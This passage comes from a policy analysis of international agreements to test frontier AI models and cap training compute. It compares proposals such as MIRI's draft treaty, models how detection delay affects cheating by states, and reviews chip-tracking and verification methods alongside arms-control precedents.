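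The US-China dialogue is the best existing venue for the minimum agreement because it includes both governments, and one of them has already raised testing there. The network has more experience, but the United States and other members would have to admit China. WAICO does not include the United States, and the UN's scientific panel is not allowed to prescribe policy.

The standards bodies ISO and IEC issued a joint statement on AI with the International Telecommunication Union in December 2025. ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025) lists commitments that include attention to human rights and the social effects of technology. These bodies could standardize terms and reporting formats for both camps, but they are a poor place to discuss secret tests.

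Trade officials could sign the agreement, but they would need a technical group to run it. CAISI could represent the United States in that group. China's present association does not appear to have the authority to test Chinese companies' models, so China would have to give one institute that authority. Other countries could join later if they ran the same tests on the open-weight models and accepted the same duty to give notice.

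## Could states agree on limiting computing power?

The minimum testing agreement would leave each government free to decide what to do about a dangerous model. A limit on computing power would instead prevent companies and governments from training some models. Many of its supporters would prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

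Computing power is a practical substitute, since regulators can count it and few suppliers control it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs big buildings and a lot of electricity. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares AI chips with nuclear goods under export controls. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

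### The main proposals

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which AI safety institutes would set and revise the compute threshold, and they suggest no figure themselves. A developer could exceed the threshold if the institutes judged the risks acceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards and eventually inspect data centres. Under a supporting Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules on frontier AI. When Belfield wrote, several national rules used a threshold of about 10²⁶ FLOP for extra scrutiny.

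The strictest of the three comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full draft treaty. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters.

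| Proposal or law | Threshold | Institution | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Safety institutes choose it; oversight above it | Network of safety institutes | Governments pause the model; no set penalty for a government that refuses |
| Inspection agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | About 10²⁶ FLOP at first; oversight above it | Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Loss of advanced chip imports |
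| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Monitoring from 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | Council of the United States and China, each with a veto, and a technical body | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |
| EU AI Act | Extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP; no cap | European Commission | Fines or removal from the EU market |

The EU allows developers to train models above its threshold, while MIRI's proposal would ban training above a tenth of that threshold. Some existing models had already used more computing power than MIRI's limit would allow. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

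Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found strict caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP across four proposals, a thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. A government that doubts the danger could cite the same uncertainty to argue for a much higher cap.

### How soon a breach must come to light

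The earlier example of two racing powers can show what enforcement requires. Restraint was worth 3 a year, cheating 5 until the other state found out, and an open race 1. If cheating now goes unnoticed for *k* years, and δ is again the weight on next year's payoff, the total values are:

- restraint: 3/(1 − δ)
- cheating: [5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ]/(1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ 1/2. If cheating is discovered after one year, the minimum δ is 0.50, as before, but if it is discovered after four years, the minimum is 0.84. A government with a δ of 0.7 would therefore keep an agreement that exposed cheating within a year, but would break one that took four years to expose it.

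The organization that hosts the agreement can help states choose where to meet, as in the hold-out game, but it helps them keep a limit only if it speeds up detection or increases the penalty for cheating. With a four-year delay, sanctions that reduced a cheating state's payoff after the collapse from 1 to −1 would lower the minimum δ from 0.84 to 0.76. Cutting the delay to two years without sanctions would lower it more, to 0.71.

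The example also assumes that a secret project stops benefiting its owner once others discover it. If the project had already given its owner a lasting lead worth at least 3 a year, the threat of collapse would not deter that state from cheating, even with δ close to 1, so inspectors would have to find the project before it succeeded.

### What inspectors could check

Verification involves tracking new chips, watching the ones governments have declared, and finding the ones they have hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and found that most attention had gone to watching declared chips.

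Inspectors could register new chips at a small number of factories and track them to data centres. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging. After installation, servers at known places could work out roughly where a chip is by sending it coded messages and timing its replies, which cannot travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine checks that could be working within about a year, covering where chips are, who uses them and for what. They designed them for American export controls but think these checks could also help monitor an international agreement.

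Inspectors can already visit a declared site, but visits are labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. Power meters show that chips are working hard, but not whether they are training a model or simulating the climate. Software that combines several signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to evade detection.

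Chips that securely count and report their own operations would be more informative, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of them into use would take another four. Even if work began now, the chips might not be useful until 2032 or later. Ansari finds that the methods a treaty needs most are generally the least mature. Until those methods are ready, inspectors who cannot tell what a declared cluster is doing could insist on switching it off. That would be effective but expensive, and governments would accept it only if they were very worried.

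Hidden chips are the hardest problem. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment visible to satellites. In one small test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten add that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if a government concealed its sites.

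How much this matters depends on the cap. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their top speed in a low-precision format would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The table uses the same speed per chip for larger clusters and higher caps.

| Hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |
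| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

A low cap is therefore easy to break in secret. A cluster of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could pass MIRI's limit in less than two weeks. But a state that slightly exceeded a low cap would gain only a model like those of 2025. To gain a decisive lead, it would probably have to exceed the cap by much more, which would take longer or need a larger site. A high cap is easier to verify but leaves less room for error if dangerous abilities appear sooner than expected.

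People may reveal what satellites miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on equipment in or attached to the chips and still need research. Governments could use the other three (whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence) much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

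The value of adding layers can be estimated from the same payoffs. If cheating has a probability *q* of discovery each year, restraint holds when δ is at least 1/(1 + *q*). Suppose each layer has a 30% chance a year of exposing a secret project:

- one layer: *q* = 0.30, so δ must be at least 0.77
- three independent layers: *q* = 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66, so δ must be at least 0.60
- six independent layers: *q* = 1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88, so δ must be at least 0.53

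On these invented figures, the three layers that rely on people would provide most of the benefit of all six. Real layers would be less independent than these figures assume, since a government that intimidates whistleblowers can also coach its staff before interviews.

False alarms would also be a problem. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide may draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about what 100 H100s need. If a detection method wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to investigate 100 to 300 compliant sites. To keep false alarms from ending the agreement, the parties would need a right to inspect suspicious sites at short notice.

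*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, given political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries. It also finds that the vast majority of methods need years of research before they can be used. Both can be true if governments accept crude and intrusive checks at first, such as stationing resident inspectors and keeping chips idle.

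### What arms control suggests

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five arms control and export control arrangements. It concluded that verification was essential, mainly because inspectors had been vital to the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, had failed to detect the Soviet programme.

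Even regimes with inspectors missed violations. Iran began a secret nuclear programme in the late 1990s, which an Iranian opposition group exposed in 2002. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. As with the Soviet biological programme, the first warning came from people rather than instruments. This supports protecting whistleblowers in an AI agreement, although two known cases cannot show how many violations stayed secret.

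Inspections also work only as long as both countries allow them. The first START treaty, which reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, let each country keep inspectors at certain sites around the clock to check every vehicle large enough to carry a restricted item. A similar arrangement could work at chip factories. But Russia halted inspections under a later treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would respect the treaty's numerical limits, but neither could fully check that the other did. The treaty expired in February 2026. A crisis over Taiwan could likewise lead the United States and China to close their data centres to inspectors.

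The IAEA cannot punish violations itself, so it reports them to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency with the same arrangement might deter smaller states, but the two leading powers would have to rely on their own responses to each other's violations.

Rules on computing power would also need frequent revision, and requiring consensus makes that difficult. Critics have accused Russia of blocking updates to the export control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of arms-exporting states that decides by consensus. To avoid this, MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless both Washington and Beijing approve it, so either government could still restore the old limit.

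### Who would have to join

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. A deal between the two would cover about four-fifths of that computing power. The rest would still be far more than a prohibited training run needs, so other countries would have to join before long.

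Most American chips would be easy to register. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so inspectors could begin with their records.

China's register would be harder to verify. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. American officials would therefore have to judge a Chinese declaration using an estimate with a range of more than a million H100-equivalents, and the table above shows what even 1,000 could do. An honest register would also reveal which companies had obtained chips in breach of American law, so Washington might have to offer an amnesty to get one.

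The countries that supply chips and equipment matter almost as much, because nobody could track new chips reliably without Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Including Taiwan is awkward because China claims it and would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

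China's dependence on foreign technology gives Washington some influence. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that a worldwide chip shortage has increased American leverage. But the United States has already offered China some of what it might have traded for a limit on computing power. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip in China, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

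### Better algorithms, use after training, and frozen leads

Better training methods could weaken a fixed cap faster than the yearly halving in the earlier example. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP could match today's run of 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and MIRI's draft does not require monitoring of runs below 10²². Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may alone have cut the computing power needed by a factor of seven.

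Governments could lower the cap as methods improve, as Anthony Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). But smaller clusters could then breach it, and those are the hardest for inspectors to find. MIRI's draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues admit that this is normally a bad idea, but think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so interviews and whistleblowers could reveal violations. This is probably the hardest part of the proposal to accept. A research ban would be harder to define than a FLOP limit, and an authoritarian government could use it to control scientists.

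A training cap also does little to control how people use a model afterwards. A model can become more capable if it uses more computing power on each answer, and a company can run many copies at once. Ansari describes other ways around a threshold, such as enlarging a model after its initial training or using a large model to train a smaller one. MIRI's separate limit on further training addresses part of this problem. But by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe in use, governments would have to control use too, which would require much more intrusive inspection.

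The remaining objection, that limits favour whoever is ahead, applies to a freeze on the number of chips, which would preserve an American advantage of about seven to one. A cap on the size of each training run would instead hurt the leader. Both countries can easily reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the additional American chips would no longer produce larger models. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Because the two limits hurt different countries, negotiators could combine them. China might accept a chip register and controls on new supply if the United States accepted a cap on training runs.

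### Where governments could negotiate

No existing venue has everything that a compute limit would need.

| Venue | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | The two most important countries, and a chance to bargain over chips | Inspectors, a mandate for a treaty, and the other governments in the chip supply chain |
| United Nations | Nearly every country, and a scientific panel | A mandate to set limits; most members want more computing power |
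| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Technical staff from the United States, Japan, South Korea and the EU | China, Taiwan, and any power to inspect |
| WAICO | China and a treaty open to other states | The United States and the main foreign chip suppliers |
| G20 | Both powers, Japan, South Korea and the EU | Taiwan, a permanent staff, and a way round one objector |
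| Wassenaar Arrangement | Experience with export controls, and most of the main suppliers | China, Taiwan, inspectors, and a way round one objector |

None of these venues has inspectors who can enter a data centre, so none would yet help detect a breach sooner. As with testing, the most plausible route would begin in the US–China dialogue. The two governments would then need a new inspectorate, which the governments of chip-making countries would have to help design.

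Scher and colleagues also suggest reaching their treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building measures. The United States and China could first exchange lists of every data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. The exchange would not require limits or site visits, and each government could check much of the other's list by satellite. If a large site was missing, that would help the other government judge how far to trust a stricter agreement.
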